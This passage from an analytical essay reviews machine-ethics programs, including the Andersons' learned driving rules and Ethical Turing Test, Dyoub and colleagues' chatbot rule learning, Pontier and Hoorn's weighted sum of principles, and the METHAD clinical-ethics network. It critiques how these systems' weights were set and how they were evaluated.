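Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases can't capture everything one might expect of an assisted-driving system, and reply that more cases are likely to refine the rule. If the ethicist enters the swerve around the child, the program has to exclude the reverse, (0, 2, -2, 0, -4). The only way to do this and still cover the weaving driver is to add a bound on harm to the lane clause. A bound of -3 is enough:

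- lane ≥ 1 and harm ≥ -3

The rule then gives the right answer for this child, but giving the child's life a higher value makes the correction weaker. If the ethicist had scored the child like the pedestrian in case 6, with harm values of -1 and 1, the new bound would have had to be -1, and the lane clause would have given way to any significant harm. With the more serious score, the bound stays at -3, so the rule still gives both answers for a swerve that prevents a milder injury, with a harm differential of 2.

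The rule also doesn't resolve the case where the driver swerves around an object and taking control would steer the car back into it. The collision clause supports leaving the driver in control, while the lane clause supports the system taking over. Resolving this conflict requires another case, so adding cases refines the rule, but only one conflict at a time.

Even where the rule gives a single answer, the training cases may not determine it. Suppose a driver is slightly over the speed limit, with speed values of -1 and 1, as in the drive to the hospital. The printed rule supports taking control. But replacing the fourth clause with "speed limit ≥ 3" and lowering the speed bound in the fifth to -3 gives a rule that fits all six cases equally well and does not support taking control. Most people probably have a view on whether the car should overrule this driver, but the answer here depends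 on which of the two rules the learner finds.

### The Ethical Turing Test

Anderson and Anderson devised an Ethical Turing Test to evaluate the rules. An ethicist and the program answer the same questions, and the program passes if "a significant number" of its answers match the ethicist's, though Anderson and Anderson set no exact number. In Alan Turing's original test, a judge tried to tell a machine from a person in conversation, whereas this test only compares answers.

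The test had 28 multiple-choice questions in four domains: medication reminders, reconsidering a patient's refusal of treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Seventeen questions repeated training cases, and the other 11 were new. The driving part used all six training cases and added two questions, one about a driver mildly exceeding the speed limit and one about a driver braking for a bale of hay with no vehicle behind.

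Five ethicists took the test, and 123 of their 140 answers, or 88 per cent, agreed with the program's. One of them, the project's own ethicist, agreed with the program on every question. Of the other four, two disagreed on three questions each, one on four and one on seven. Without the project's ethicist, agreement was 95 of 112 answers, or 85 per cent.

Anderson and Anderson put more weight on another result, from which they conclude that there was a consensus on all 28 questions. All five ethicists agreed with the program on 17 questions, and a majority agreed with it on the other 11. But the ethicists' 17 disagreements with the program fall on those 11 questions, with at most two on any one, so two ethicists must have disagreed with it on six of them. All of the disagreements came from the four ethicists outside the project. On those six questions the outsiders were therefore split evenly,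 and the project's own ethicist supplied the majority.

The most disputed domain was treatment refusal, the dilemma for which the Andersons built MedEthEx. They suggest the disagreement matters less because the subject is ethically sensitive and a machine is unlikely to decide such cases by itself. However, they had already programmed a robot with the rule they learned from this dilemma.

An agreement rate of 85 per cent is well above chance, which would be about 50 per cent if each question offered two actions, as the dilemmas do. The result is good evidence that the verdicts in the training set weren't peculiar to one ethicist. It is weaker evidence that the learned rules generalise, because a complete and consistent rule always reproduces its training cases. Only the 11 new questions test generalisation, and neither of the two about driving involves a conflict between staying in the lane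 and someone's safety. A rule could match the ethicists on every question and still not give a single answer for the child in the road. Matching ethicists' answers also doesn't make a rule right, unless their judgement carries authority of its own.

Anderson and Anderson expect a higher score if they reword the questions "to more pointedly reflect the ethical features involved". This would probably work, but it would make the test easier by directing ethicists to the listed features, when those who disagree may be responding to something the list omits. GenEth treats a disagreement between two training cases as a clue to such an omission. It would make sense to treat the 17 disagreements in the test the same way and look there for missing duties.

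Still, the Andersons did more evaluation than most. Dyoub and Lisi (2025), in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, report that most attempts to implement machine ethics have no evaluation or only an informal one.

### Rules for customer-service chatbots

Abeer Dyoub, Stefania Costantini and Francesca Lisi have applied inductive logic programming to the ethics of customer service. Companies have codes of conduct that require honesty or empathy, but *Learning Answer Set Programming Rules For Ethical Machines* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2019) points out that these terms are open to interpretation and can change meaning with context. This leaves a gap between the code and the particular case, similar to the one that specification is supposed to fill in medical ethics. The researchers want a program to fill the gap in customer service by learning detailed rules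 from examples.

Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019), in *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming*, work through a small example. The chatbot starts with a few general rules, for instance that giving customers incorrect information is unethical. A trainer then types in customers' questions and possible answers, and labels each answer ethical or unethical. The learning program, called ILED, revises its rule after each example if necessary:

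- The chatbot calls a product a healthy way to lose weight, without supporting evidence. The trainer labels this unethical, and the first rule is that every answer is unethical.
- The chatbot gives an answer that evidence supports. The trainer accepts it, and the rule now condemns only answers without evidence.
- The chatbot warns that customers will get fat without the product. This exploits their emotions and spreads a false belief, and the trainer labels it unethical.
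- The chatbot exploits customers' emotions but spreads no false belief. The trainer accepts this, and the rule now condemns answers that lack evidence or spread a false belief.

Like GenEth, the method starts from an extremely general rule and narrows it, but its task is simpler. Each feature is either present or absent, and the program classifies one answer at a time instead of comparing two actions. It never has to decide between conflicting duties.

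The example also shows how easily a trainer can teach something unintended. Dyoub and colleagues write that it is unethical to evoke fear or sadness to manipulate customers, yet the trainer accepts an answer that exploits emotions as long as it spreads no false belief. No rule consistent with this example can classify an answer as unethical only because it exploits emotions. Readers can notice the discrepancy because the rule is short and written in plain logic, which is one of the main arguments for this type of learning.

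Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020) develop that argument in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*. They cite an experiment in which participants couldn't work out a concept from the data themselves but could apply the definition that such a program had learned. Dyoub and colleagues want competent judges or ethicists to write the rules, or at least to approve a program's rules by consensus. Approval would be a useful safeguard, but the driving rule suggests that reviewers need to do more than read carefully, since each of its five clauses looks harmless until they compare it with the others.

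The 2019 chatbot experiment used a small set of invented examples, with tests in real chats left for future work. In a follow-up, Dyoub, Costantini and colleagues describe the approach as a way to evaluate a chatbot's answers against a company's code of conduct.

### Patient refusals in 2025

Researchers still use inductive logic programming in neighbouring fields. For example, *XAI-LAW* (2026) presents a tool that learns legal decisions. Two papers from 2025 return to the example of the patient who refuses medication, but neither involves learning rules from cases.

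*Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* describes a program that sets out both sides of the dilemma and leaves the choice to a person. The program gives weights only to the facts, not to the principles. In the paper's example, a severely ill patient with reduced mental capacity firmly refuses a drug. The risk of physical harm has a weight of 7 and the refusal a weight of 9, so the program slightly favours not giving the drug. MedEthEx would recommend trying again, because the refusal is not fully autonomous and the patient may come to serious harm. The programs differ because the 9 measures how reluctant the patient is. A confused patient who refuses adamantly therefore gets more deference than one who hesitates, which seems wrong.

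Dyoub and Lisi have a care robot estimate the risk to the patient from two inputs, the severity of the illness and the patient's mental condition, and then choose among three responses. Experts write the rules by hand. The rules use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true, so a patient can count as severely ill to a degree of 0.9. Leaving the degrees aside, the rules give these results:

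| | Good mental condition | Average | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mild illness** | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| **Moderate illness** | Accept | Try again later | Try again now |
| **Severe illness** | Try again later | Try again now | Try again now |

Unlike MedEthEx, the robot can come back later. It returns to a severely ill patient even if their mental condition is good, whereas MedEthEx accepts a fully autonomous refusal whatever the danger.

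Dyoub and Lisi then check the rules in two ways. They first convert them into a Petri net, a diagram that allows a systematic search for missing links, contradictions, circular reasoning and redundant rules, and find none. They then compare the rules with a reference model drawn up with experts in the field, and find that the rules omit the long-term consequences of missing the medication and that no rule covers returning later when the immediate risk is low but those consequences are serious. After they make these additions, one of two numerical checks still fails, because the model gives "try again later" a degree of truth of 0.64 for a certain patient and the experts expected it to be above 0.7.

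GenEth would need two contradictory verdicts to reveal the missing factor, such as different verdicts on two low-risk patients, only one of whom faces serious consequences later. The reference model shows the factor directly, but only because the experts had already thought of it.

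## Pontier and Hoorn's weighted sum of principles

A designer can give each principle a fixed weight and have the machine choose the action with the highest weighted sum, instead of having it learn a rule. *Toward machines that behave ethically better than humans do* (Pontier and Hoorn, 2012) describes such a program, built at VU University Amsterdam. Pontier and Hoorn tried it on six cases of patients refusing treatment, which the Andersons had already used as examples for MedEthEx. The Andersons had rejected weighted sums as not expressive enough, so the program also tests whether they were right.

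### The formula and one patient

The program describes each action by three numbers from -1 to 1, which state how well the action serves non-maleficence, beneficence and autonomy. Pontier and Hoorn left out justice because the expert verdicts they wanted to match don't involve it. The score of an action is:

morality = 0.74 × non-maleficence + 0.52 × beneficence + 1 × autonomy

If an action's autonomy value is 1, the maximum, the program adds a bonus of 2. It then picks the action with the higher score.

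Take the patient who refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs. Trying again to persuade this patient would serve non-maleficence and beneficence fully (1 and 1) but go somewhat against autonomy (-0.5). Accepting the refusal has the values -1, -1 and 1. The scores are:

- try again: 0.74 + 0.52 - 0.5 = 0.76
- accept: -0.74 - 0.52 + 1 = -0.26, plus the bonus of 2 = 1.74

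The program recommends accepting the refusal, as the experts do. Without the bonus it would have recommended trying again.

### Six patients and six matches

The program matched the expert verdict in all six cases. Pontier and Hoorn credit the expert verdicts to Buchanan and Brock's book. The input values, listed in the order non-maleficence, beneficence, autonomy, are those of MedEthEx divided by two. The scores below follow from the formula and differ by a few hundredths from some of the printed ones.

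| Patient | Try again | Accept | Score for trying again | Score for accepting | Experts' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Irrational fear, fatal infection | 1, 1, -0.5 | -1, -1, 0.5 | 0.76 | -0.76 | Try again |
| 2. Religious belief, fatal infection | 1, 1, -0.5 | -1, -1, 1 | 0.76 | 1.74 | Accept |
| 3. Religious belief, mild complications | 0.5, 0.5, -0.5 | -0.5, -0.5, 1 | 0.13 | 2.37 | Accept |
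| 4. False rumour, symptom relief | 0, 0.5, -0.5 | 0, -0.5, 0.5 | -0.24 | 0.24 | Accept |
| 5. Denial, chemotherapy | 0.5, 0.5, -0.5 | -0.5, -0.5, 0.5 | 0.13 | -0.13 | Try again |
| 6. Depression, facial surgery | 0, 1, -0.5 | 0, -1, 0.5 | 0.02 | -0.02 | Try again |

The last match is very narrow. If beneficence had a weight of 0.49 instead of 0.52, the program would have left alone the patient with the facial growth.

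### How the weights were chosen

Pontier and Hoorn took the order of the weights from the Andersons' one-sentence summary of the MedEthEx rule, which they present as the consensus in medical ethics. Since the rule protects every fully autonomous refusal and sets a lower threshold for harm than for lost benefit, they put autonomy first, non-maleficence second and beneficence third. They don't explain the exact values of 0.74 and 0.52.

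This makes the test circular. The Andersons had learned that rule from patients 2, 4, 5 and 6, so four of the six test cases had already helped determine the order of the weights. Pontier and Hoorn also knew all six verdicts in advance, and added the bonus so that the program would never question a fully autonomous decision.

No choice of weights would have made the bonus unnecessary, for the same reason that no weights fit MedEthEx's own scoring. Pontier and Hoorn concede the Andersons' point, but add that most laypeople might agree with the weighted sum without the bonus and question a refusal of life-saving medication.

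With the bonus in place, many sets of weights match all six verdicts. If autonomy keeps its weight of 1, the program matches them whenever beneficence has a weight between 0.5 and 1 and the weights of beneficence and non-maleficence add up to between 1 and 1.75. About a third of all pairs of weights between 0 and 1 meet these conditions. The program could therefore have failed the test with badly chosen weights (giving every principle a weight of 1 gets patient 2 wrong), but it was unlikely to fail when the designers were free to adjust them.

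The six cases also provide no evidence that non-maleficence outranks beneficence. Of the pairs in which non-maleficence has the higher weight, 22 per cent pass, compared with 47 per cent of those in which beneficence does.

A better test would have been all eighteen kinds of refusal that MedEthEx covers. The published weights agree with the MedEthEx rule on seventeen. They disagree when a patient's refusal is less than fully autonomous and treatment would prevent some harm without otherwise improving the patient's life. Accepting the refusal scores 0.5 - 0.37 = 0.13 and trying again scores -0.13, so the program accepts. But the consensus that Pontier and Hoorn cite is to challenge a refusal whenever non-maleficence is violated at all. To get this case right, non-maleficence would need a weight above 1, more than autonomy has, and the priority of autonomy would then depend entirely on the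 bonus.

### What a single total guarantees

Weighted sums have advantages over the MedEthEx rule. Every action gets a number, so the program can compare any two actions without preferring each to the other, and it can rank any number of actions without cycles. The MedEthEx rule could not rank the three options of the carer whose patient keeps skipping a drug. Pontier and Hoorn's formula can, though one may dislike the order. With the duty values from that example halved, it gives -0.26 for reporting, 0 for reminding and 2.26 for doing nothing.

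The bonus doesn't change this, because it depends only on the action's own autonomy value. It also lets the program match the Andersons' four training verdicts without producing circles, which no rule based only on duty differentials can do. Since all the weights are positive, an action that is better on one principle and worse on none always scores higher.

The bonus is seriously flawed, however, because only an autonomy value of exactly 1 earns the extra 2 points, although the program accepts any value from -1 to 1. If the religious patient's autonomy were 0.99, accepting the refusal would score -0.27 and the program would recommend trying again. Pontier and Hoorn doubt that any patient is ever fully autonomous, and suggest that this one may be under pressure from a religious leader. If they are right, the program should never award the bonus, and the bonus would not fix the case it was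 designed for.

### What a single total trades away

In a weighted sum, a gain on one principle can offset a loss on another. Suppose the patient with an irrational fear of medication is competent, persuasion has failed, and a designer adds treatment by force as an option. Forcing the antibiotic on the patient has the values 1, 1 and -1, for a score of 0.26. Accepting the refusal scores -0.76, so the program would recommend force. The MedEthEx rule would not, because its first clause protects the patient's decision once the autonomy differential reaches 3, regardless of the other principles.

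Small benefits can add up in the same way. Pontier and Hoorn want the program to estimate the total good an action does for everyone, but the formula takes only one beneficence value per action. If a designer entered a separate value for each person affected, each benefit of 0.1 would add 0.052 to the score. Respecting one patient's fully autonomous refusal to take part in a study scores 3, including the bonus, and overriding it scores -1. The program would therefore recommend overriding the refusal if the study brought that small benefit to 77 other people. A larger bonus would raise the number of people required but would not remove the problem. Jeremy, the Andersons' utilitarian program, had the same weakness when it recommended killing one person to save five.

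*Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer 2020), a survey of the field, lists this among the standard difficulties of consequentialist designs: adding the numbers may be inappropriate even when every consequence has one. The survey also notes that weighing rules against each other assumes that the designer has already identified all the relevant ones. An example from Pontier and Hoorn illustrates this second problem. A fully autonomous request for euthanasia would have the same three values as the religious patient's refusal, so the program would support it by the same margin. Many people see an important difference between letting a patient die and killing one, and many legal systems do too, but that difference is not represented in any of the three values.

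A fixed weight also has to be right in every situation. Page (2012), in *The four principles*, tested whether people have such weights. She asked 94 first-year psychology students which principle in each pair they preferred and how strongly, then calculated each student's weights from the answers. Non-maleficence had the highest average weight, at 0.25, compared with 0.16 for autonomy and 0.15 for beneficence. The students also judged four medical dilemmas, and their weights did not seem to predict those judgements. Page describes an earlier study in which Israeli social workers also gave their principles different importance from case to case.

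The finding that autonomy came well behind non-maleficence needs some caution, because Page counted confidentiality and truth-telling as separate principles, while Pontier and Hoorn treat them as parts of autonomy. The failure to predict judgements matters more, because it suggests that even a careful survey would not have produced weights that reproduce people's verdicts on particular patients, at least among students without clinical experience.

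Lindblom and Gustavsson (2026), in *Computer programs for moral advice*, object to a newer plan for moral AI that would survey people's moral views, estimate how they weigh different considerations, and combine the results into group judgements. They argue that the training data should consist of reasons rather than preferences, and that ranking considerations is a poor substitute for deliberating about them. The objection also applies to Pontier and Hoorn, although they took their order of priority from ethicists instead of a survey. If a doctor asked why the patient with the facial growth needs another conversation, their method would show that 0.52 is greater than 0.5 rather than give a moral reason.

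### Some pressure now for more autonomy later

In the first version of the program, autonomy is a single number that someone has to supply. Pontier, Widdershoven and colleagues, in *Moral Coppélia*, calculate it from six others, each between 0 and 1. Following Isaiah Berlin's distinction between two kinds of liberty, they separate negative autonomy, which is freedom from interference by others, from positive autonomy, which is the ability to make a considered choice:

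- autonomy = positive autonomy × negative autonomy
- positive autonomy = information × cognitive functioning × reflection
- negative autonomy = a weighted sum of privacy, mental integrity and physical integrity

Multiplying the factors makes each one necessary. A patient who has no information about a treatment can't make an autonomous decision about it, however clearly they think. The three parts of negative autonomy are added instead, because losing some privacy still leaves a person much of their freedom.

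The model can represent a reason for temporary coercion that the original program could not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an addicted patient scores 0.9 for information, 0.5 for cognitive functioning and 0.4 for reflection. Positive autonomy is then 0.18, and total autonomy is the same if nobody interferes. Admission to a closed clinic halves negative autonomy and reduces the total to 0.09. If treatment later raises cognitive functioning to 0.9 and reflection to 0.8, the patient leaves with a total of about 0.65. But the formula has no terms for time or probability, so it can't be used to determine how many months at 0.09 would be justified, or what chance of relapse would make the stay unacceptable.

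Pontier and colleagues applied the model to decisions of Dutch courts on medical coercion and report that it agreed with the judges. *Robots That Stimulate Autonomy*, by Pontier and Widdershoven, likewise reports matching the judge in a number of cases. It also proposes robots that restrict a person's negative autonomy to promote positive autonomy, such as one that tries to get a patient to make a healthier choice. This comes close to paternalism. Pontier and colleagues reply that positive autonomy differs from beneficence, because reflection can also lead people to accept risks to their health, as when a Jehovah's Witness refuses a blood transfusion. A robot that respected this difference would have to stop once the patient had thought it over, even if the choice remained unhealthy.

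The multiplication has a worse consequence. If a patient with severe dementia scores 0 for cognitive functioning, autonomy is 0 whether the patient is free or tied to a bed. Restraint then doesn't lower the autonomy score, and only the duty not to harm counts against it. Keeping negative autonomy as a separate term in the weighted sum would be safer, because interfering with a person would then always count against an action.

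### Trolleys, footbridges and feelings

The second extension connects the program to Silicon Coppélia, an earlier model of emotion from the same group. The purpose is to reproduce a well-known pattern in people's moral judgements. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Most people would pull a switch to send it onto another track, where it will kill one person. Most would not push a stranger off a footbridge to stop the trolley, although the numbers of deaths are the same. Pontier and colleagues conclude that principles alone can't explain the difference, and add two further terms to the morality score:

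expected satisfaction = w₁ × morality + w₂ × expected utility for the agent + w₃ × expected emotional state

The last term is higher the closer an action is expected to bring the agent to its desired emotions. Suppose that the first two terms favour saving the five by 0.3 in both dilemmas. If the emotional term subtracts 0.1 for pulling the switch and 0.4 for pushing the stranger, the agent pulls the switch but does not push the stranger. With these terms, the program could reproduce both of the usual answers. But a designer can fit two opposite answers by choosing the emotional values, so reproducing them is weak evidence for the model.

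The explanation behind the values is easier to test. Pontier and colleagues think people react differently because the stranger on the footbridge is close by. PsyPost's *Physical distance shapes moral choices in sacrificial dilemmas* describes an experiment that partly supports this: participants were more willing to sacrifice one person for five when the scenario implied greater distance, and felt less guilt and shame about it. But the cases also differ in that the stranger's body is what stops the trolley on the footbridge, whereas diverting the trolley to the side track would save the five even if nobody were there. The program's three principles can't separate the two cases, but adding a principle against using people merely as a means would do so without any emotion.

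The group's most demanding test was to predict criminal choices. Researchers asked 153 participants how likely they were to make a criminal choice in four scenarios, and measured how risky the choice seemed to them, how they felt about it, and how honest and humble they were. Pontier and colleagues tuned the model on half of the participants and predicted the choices of the other half. The full model predicted them better than versions that used only the moral, rational or emotional part. Unlike in the test with the six patients, the model could have failed here, because the group did not use the second half of the data to tune it.

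It is a test of psychology, however, and success means accurately predicting when people will act wrongly. In Pontier and colleagues' nursing version of the trolley problem, one patient needs help with the toilet while five others need feeding. A carer might make the one patient wait, but not if that patient were the carer's own daughter. A care robot that reproduced this tendency would neglect patients it had no attachment to. Pontier and Hoorn would give morality somewhat less weight in companion robots and fictional characters, but in medical decision support they want the moral score to settle any conflict between the principles.

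## METHAD, a network trained on 69 clinical ethics cases

In 2022, Lukas Meier, Alice Hein, Klaus Diepold and Alena Buyx, a team of ethicists and engineers at the Technical University of Munich, presented METHAD (Medical Ethics Advisor), which advises on whether to start, continue or stop a treatment. Its advice is a number between 0 (strongly against the treatment) and 1 (strongly in favour). A learning algorithm sets METHAD's 54 weights from past cases, whereas Pontier and Hoorn chose three weights by hand for a single type of dilemma.

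Meier and colleagues knew of only one earlier adviser for clinical ethics, MedEthEx, which dealt with patients who refuse treatment. They considered this one of the less controversial subjects because the law already gives competent patients the right to refuse. In its first trials, however, METHAD had the most difficulty with refusals by competent patients.

### Between logical rules and deep networks

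Meier and colleagues chose a fuzzy cognitive map as a compromise between logical rules and deep neural networks. They thought logical rules were too rigid, and deep networks need far more cases than a team can find and describe by hand. Deep networks also form their own internal categories, so nobody could have identified the part that represents autonomy.

In a fuzzy cognitive map, people choose and name every node. The ethicists on the team could therefore decide which concepts to include and which should influence which. After training, they could check whether each link had the sign and strength they expected.

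The argument from scarce data has since become much weaker. ChatGPT appeared eight months after METHAD, and a language model can discuss a clinical dilemma without a special training set. The argument from readability still holds, because nobody can inspect a large language model node by node in this way.

Meier and colleagues illustrate the logical approach with a rule that doctors should follow the wishes of any patient who is of age and fully capable of consent. This rule would have prevented METHAD's worst mistake.

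### Twenty answers about a patient

A doctor or nurse, ideally together with the patient, answers up to twenty questions. Like the earlier programs, METHAD leaves out justice. The main inputs are:

| Topic | What the user enters |
|---|---|
| Background | The patient's present health and quality of life, and how both would probably develop without the treatment |
| Beneficence | Possible gains in life expectancy and quality of life, how likely they are, and whether the patient would rather live longer or live better |
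| Non-maleficence | Possible losses in life expectancy and quality of life, how likely they are, and how much risk the patient is willing to take |
| Autonomy | The patient's wishes, age and decisional capacity, any advance directive and how well it fits the situation, and the surrogate's view and how well the surrogate knows the patient's wishes |

An advance directive is a document in which patients state what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide. A surrogate is a person, usually a relative, who decides on the patient's behalf.

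Several of these inputs record the patient's own values. For instance, dialysis prolongs life but makes it less pleasant, and patients differ in how they weigh the two, so the program has a slider for this preference. Meier and colleagues also warn that outsiders often underestimate the quality of life of people with disabilities, and they let the user choose a questionnaire suited to the illness.

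METHAD has four levels of decisional capacity (not, marginally, moderately and fully capable) instead of the usual yes or no, because many ethicists now think that the preferences of patients without full capacity should still be given some weight. Meier and colleagues call this an experimental addition.

If a patient lacks capacity, standard practice is to consult the advance directive first, then a surrogate, and to use the patient's best interests if nobody knows what the patient would have wanted. Meier and colleagues intended METHAD to respect this order, but in several places they write that the program "should learn" to do so. For instance, it would have to learn from examples that a directive deserves more weight when it fits the situation well.

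### How the map turns answers into advice

The map has 21 nodes and 54 links. Three nodes represent the principles and one represents the recommendation, which leaves at most 17 for the twenty answers, so the program must combine some answers first. A link can be positive or negative. For example, greater capacity raises the autonomy node, while an expected loss in quality of life lowers the non-maleficence node.

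At each step, every node multiplies the value of each node that influences it by the weight of the link, and adds up the results. An S-shaped function then squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. With the logistic function, a common choice for the S-shape, the calculation is:

new value of a node = 1 / (1 + e^(-x)), where x = sum over incoming links of (weight × value of the sending node)

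The program repeats this step until the values settle, and then reports the value of the recommendation node.

A much smaller map with invented weights shows the arithmetic. Suppose three links lead to the recommendation, with weights of 2 for expected benefit, -1 for expected harm and -1.5 for a refusal. A safe, life-saving drug has a benefit of 0.9 and a harm of 0.1. If the patient agrees to take it, the total is 1.8 - 0.1 = 1.7, and the function turns this into 0.85, a clear recommendation to treat. If the patient refuses, the total falls to 0.2 and the result to 0.55, just above the 0.5 that a total of 0 gives.

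### Breeding the weights

The designers drew the links, and a genetic algorithm found the weights. *Automatic Generation of Individual Fuzzy Cognitive Maps from Longitudinal Data* (2022) describes a standard method of this kind:

1. Create 100 random sets of weights.
2. Run the map with each set and measure how close its final outputs come to the target.
3. Select sets for breeding, giving better ones a higher chance.
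4. Mix the weights of the selected sets and change a few at random.
5. Repeat until a set is good enough, or for at most 100,000 generations.

METHAD's algorithm follows the same outline. Its target is the experts' verdict on each case, and it stops when performance reaches a set threshold or no longer improves.

Because the algorithm begins with random guesses, two runs on the same cases can produce different weights. The team therefore trained ten models on each training set and averaged their results. Averaging gives a steadier estimate of performance, but having ten models complicates the claim that the weights show how METHAD balances the principles. Each training set contained about 46 original cases, fewer than the number of weights, so quite different sets of weights might fit them equally well, and an ethicist would need to check the links in each of the ten models separately.

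### Cases from the textbooks

As their source of verdicts, Meier and colleagues chose cases of the kind that hospital ethics committees discuss. They took 69 of them from seven published collections, partly to avoid copying the habits of their own hospital. They rejected court judgments because judges also consider matters irrelevant to medical ethics, and public surveys because respondents could not absorb the detail of a real case.

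Many of the books suggested a solution. Where they did not, the team's own ethicists specified what a committee would most likely decide, so some of the verdicts are the developers' predictions. Verdicts could also be matters of degree, such as 0.6 instead of a plain yes.

To get more out of so few cases, the team added altered copies, each with one input changed. This helps the algorithm learn which inputs matter. For example, the team might change a competent patient to an incompetent one and adjust the verdict accordingly.

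### Treating competent patients against their will

In most of the first test cases, METHAD's advice was close to the experts' verdicts. It went wrong with fully competent patients who refused a highly beneficial treatment, such as Jehovah's Witnesses who decline a blood transfusion. METHAD's score for treating these patients anyway was consistently 0.3 to 0.6 higher than the experts' label. If the label was 0, the program therefore either recommended treatment by force or advised against it only weakly.

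Meier (2026) gives the clearest explanation in *Large Language Models versus Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for Solving Moral Dilemmas*. In the training cases, a treatment with great benefits and little risk was nearly always the right choice. Patients usually want such treatments too, so autonomy and beneficence supported the same decision in the vast majority of cases. There were too few refusals by competent patients for the algorithm to learn that autonomy takes priority when the two conflict.

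The small map with invented weights makes the same mistake, since its support for treating the refusing patient is 0.55. If this is the only competent refusal among 46 cases, correcting it would reduce the average error by at most 0.55 / 46 = 0.012. That is a small improvement for an algorithm designed to reduce the average error.

Changing the weight of a refusal from -1.5 to -4 would bring the result down to 0.09, but then a delirious patient's refusal would also block a life-saving treatment. How much a refusal should count depends on the patient's capacity. Each node only adds up its inputs, so the map has to approximate this dependence through a chain of nodes and their S-shaped functions. Finding suitable weights requires enough examples of refusals by patients with and without capacity, so the shortage of data was especially damaging.

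The team responded by adding more altered cases in which autonomy decides the outcome. In the simplified example, ten copies of the one refusal would raise its share of the average error from 0.012 to 0.11, so the algorithm could no longer get the refusal wrong and still keep the average error low. In the real program, the added cases reduced the problem. Meier and colleagues give the example of a competent patient who refuses a life-saving treatment. The recommendation starts high because the medical benefit is large, then falls until METHAD advises against treatment.

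Each added copy increases the penalty for the mistake during training, so by adding copies the designers were deciding how much autonomy should count. This decision is easier to see in the earlier programs. MedEthEx has a separate clause for fully autonomous refusals, and Pontier and Hoorn added a bonus of 2 points. A reader can find and dispute either of these, but would have to examine METHAD's training data to see how strongly its designers had pushed it towards autonomy.

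Meier and colleagues could also have changed the map directly, since they note that people can add, delete and change its nodes and links. Zakaria (2026), in *A human-centric fuzzy decision support system for medical diagnosis*, warns that weights learned only from data can drift away from clinically meaningful relations, and adds an explicit step in which experts correct the learned map. When a competent patient refuses treatment, though, a fixed rule would be safer than any weight. Committees may reasonably disagree about many of METHAD's cases, but the team itself regards the patient's right to refuse as settled law.

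### Agreement with the ethicists

To test METHAD, the team divided the cases into thirds with about the same mix of case types. It trained the program on two thirds and tested it on the remaining one, three times in all. Any output of 0.5 or more counted as a recommendation to treat. The team trained ten models for each of the three splits, so the averages cover 30 models.

| Type of case | Cases | Agreement in training | Agreement in testing |
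|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of treatment | 11 | 100% | 92% |
| Withholding or withdrawing treatment | 14 | 95% | 83% |
| Consent in minors | 11 | 94% | 81% |
| Advance directives and consent in adults | 13 | 97% | 75% |
| Beginning of life, pregnancy and abortion | 8 | 82% | 68% |
| Futile treatment | 9 | 87% | 60% |
| Mental health | 3 | 68% | 27% |
| **All cases** | **69** | **92%** | **75%** |

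In *A Fuzzy-Cognitive-Maps Approach to Decision-Making in Medical Ethics*, a companion paper for engineers, Hein, Meier and colleagues (2022) conclude that the model approximates their ethicists' answers "fairly well". The average distance between the output and the label was 0.11 in training and 0.23 in testing. Distance is a useful second measure because simple agreement can mislead. An output of 0.45 counts as wrong if the label is 0.6, although the two are close, and an output of 0.55 counts as right even if the label is 1.

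Refusals had been the problem cases but now had the best score, 92 per cent. About 9 of the 110 test predictions for the eleven refusal cases were wrong. If any of the patients in those wrong predictions were competent, METHAD was still recommending that doctors override their clear legal right to refuse.

The low score for futile treatment may have a related cause. In these cases, treatment is unlikely to help, but often a patient or relative demands it anyway. A competent patient's refusal settles the matter, but a request does not, because patients have no general right to whatever treatment they ask for. METHAD therefore has to give a patient's wishes great weight when the patient refuses treatment and much less when the patient requests it, and extra copies of refusal cases train it only to do the former.

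There were only three mental health cases, so the network had two to learn from each time, and it got about 8 of 30 predictions right. This result shows little except that three cases are too few.

### How much the network had learned

Agreement of 75 per cent means little without a baseline. If three quarters of the labels were 1 and the rest 0, a program that always recommended treatment would also agree with 75 per cent of them. Its average distance from the label would be 0.25, only slightly worse than METHAD's 0.23. Meier and colleagues' article does not report how many verdicts favoured treatment, the count needed to establish the baseline. Meier's remark that autonomy usually pointed towards treatment suggests that the set was skewed that way. But 34 of the 69 cases concern refusals, futile treatment or withdrawal, where negative verdicts should be common, so the baseline may be much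 lower than 75 per cent.

The altered copies are another reason for doubt, because if a copy of a test case was in the training set, the network had already seen the same patient with one answer changed. If every case had three copies and the computer distributed them all at random, about 96 per cent of the test cases would have at least one other version of the same case in training. Keeping each case and its copies in the same third would prevent this, but the article doesn't say whether the team did so. The drop from 92 per cent in training to 75 per cent in testing suggests that any such overlap was limited, since a network tested on slightly altered training cases should do almost as well as in training.

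The doubt is harder to dismiss for refusals, because the team made extra copies of these cases and they have the best test score. The team made the copies after seeing how METHAD failed on its test cases. Even if no refusal had copies in both the training and test sets, the earlier test results had influenced the training data, so only refusals from a new source could show how well adding the copies works.

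With 69 cases, chance alone could shift the overall result by about ten percentage points either way. All the figures also lack a human comparison. The 75 per cent result would be close to the best any program could do if a second team of ethicists agreed with the labels only 80 per cent of the time, but poor if they agreed 95 per cent of the time. The Andersons did at least put their questions to ethicists from outside the project.

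Meier and colleagues present METHAD as a proof of concept. It succeeded as one, because a small, readable network learned to give sensible advice in several types of dilemma. The team says that METHAD would need hundreds of new cases, and Meier later wrote that clinical use would require a much higher rate of agreement.

### A tool without an agreed purpose

The *American Journal of Bioethics* published METHAD with a set of commentaries, most of them critical. The title of one, *In Search of a Mission* (Biller-Andorno, Ferrario and Gloeckler, 2022), sums up a common reaction. Sauerbrei, Hallowell and Kerasidou called the program a technically sweet solution to a non-problem, meaning that its makers built it because it was an attractive thing to build.

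Meier and colleagues suggested that METHAD could help to train medical students and future ethicists, or give informal guidance to patients and relatives whose cases would never reach a committee. They also suggested that similar programs might one day decide in emergencies that require more moral decisions than people can make. This last proposal is the weakest, both because it removes the human and because somebody would have to enter up to twenty answers for each patient, including the patient's attitude to risk, when staff are already overwhelmed.

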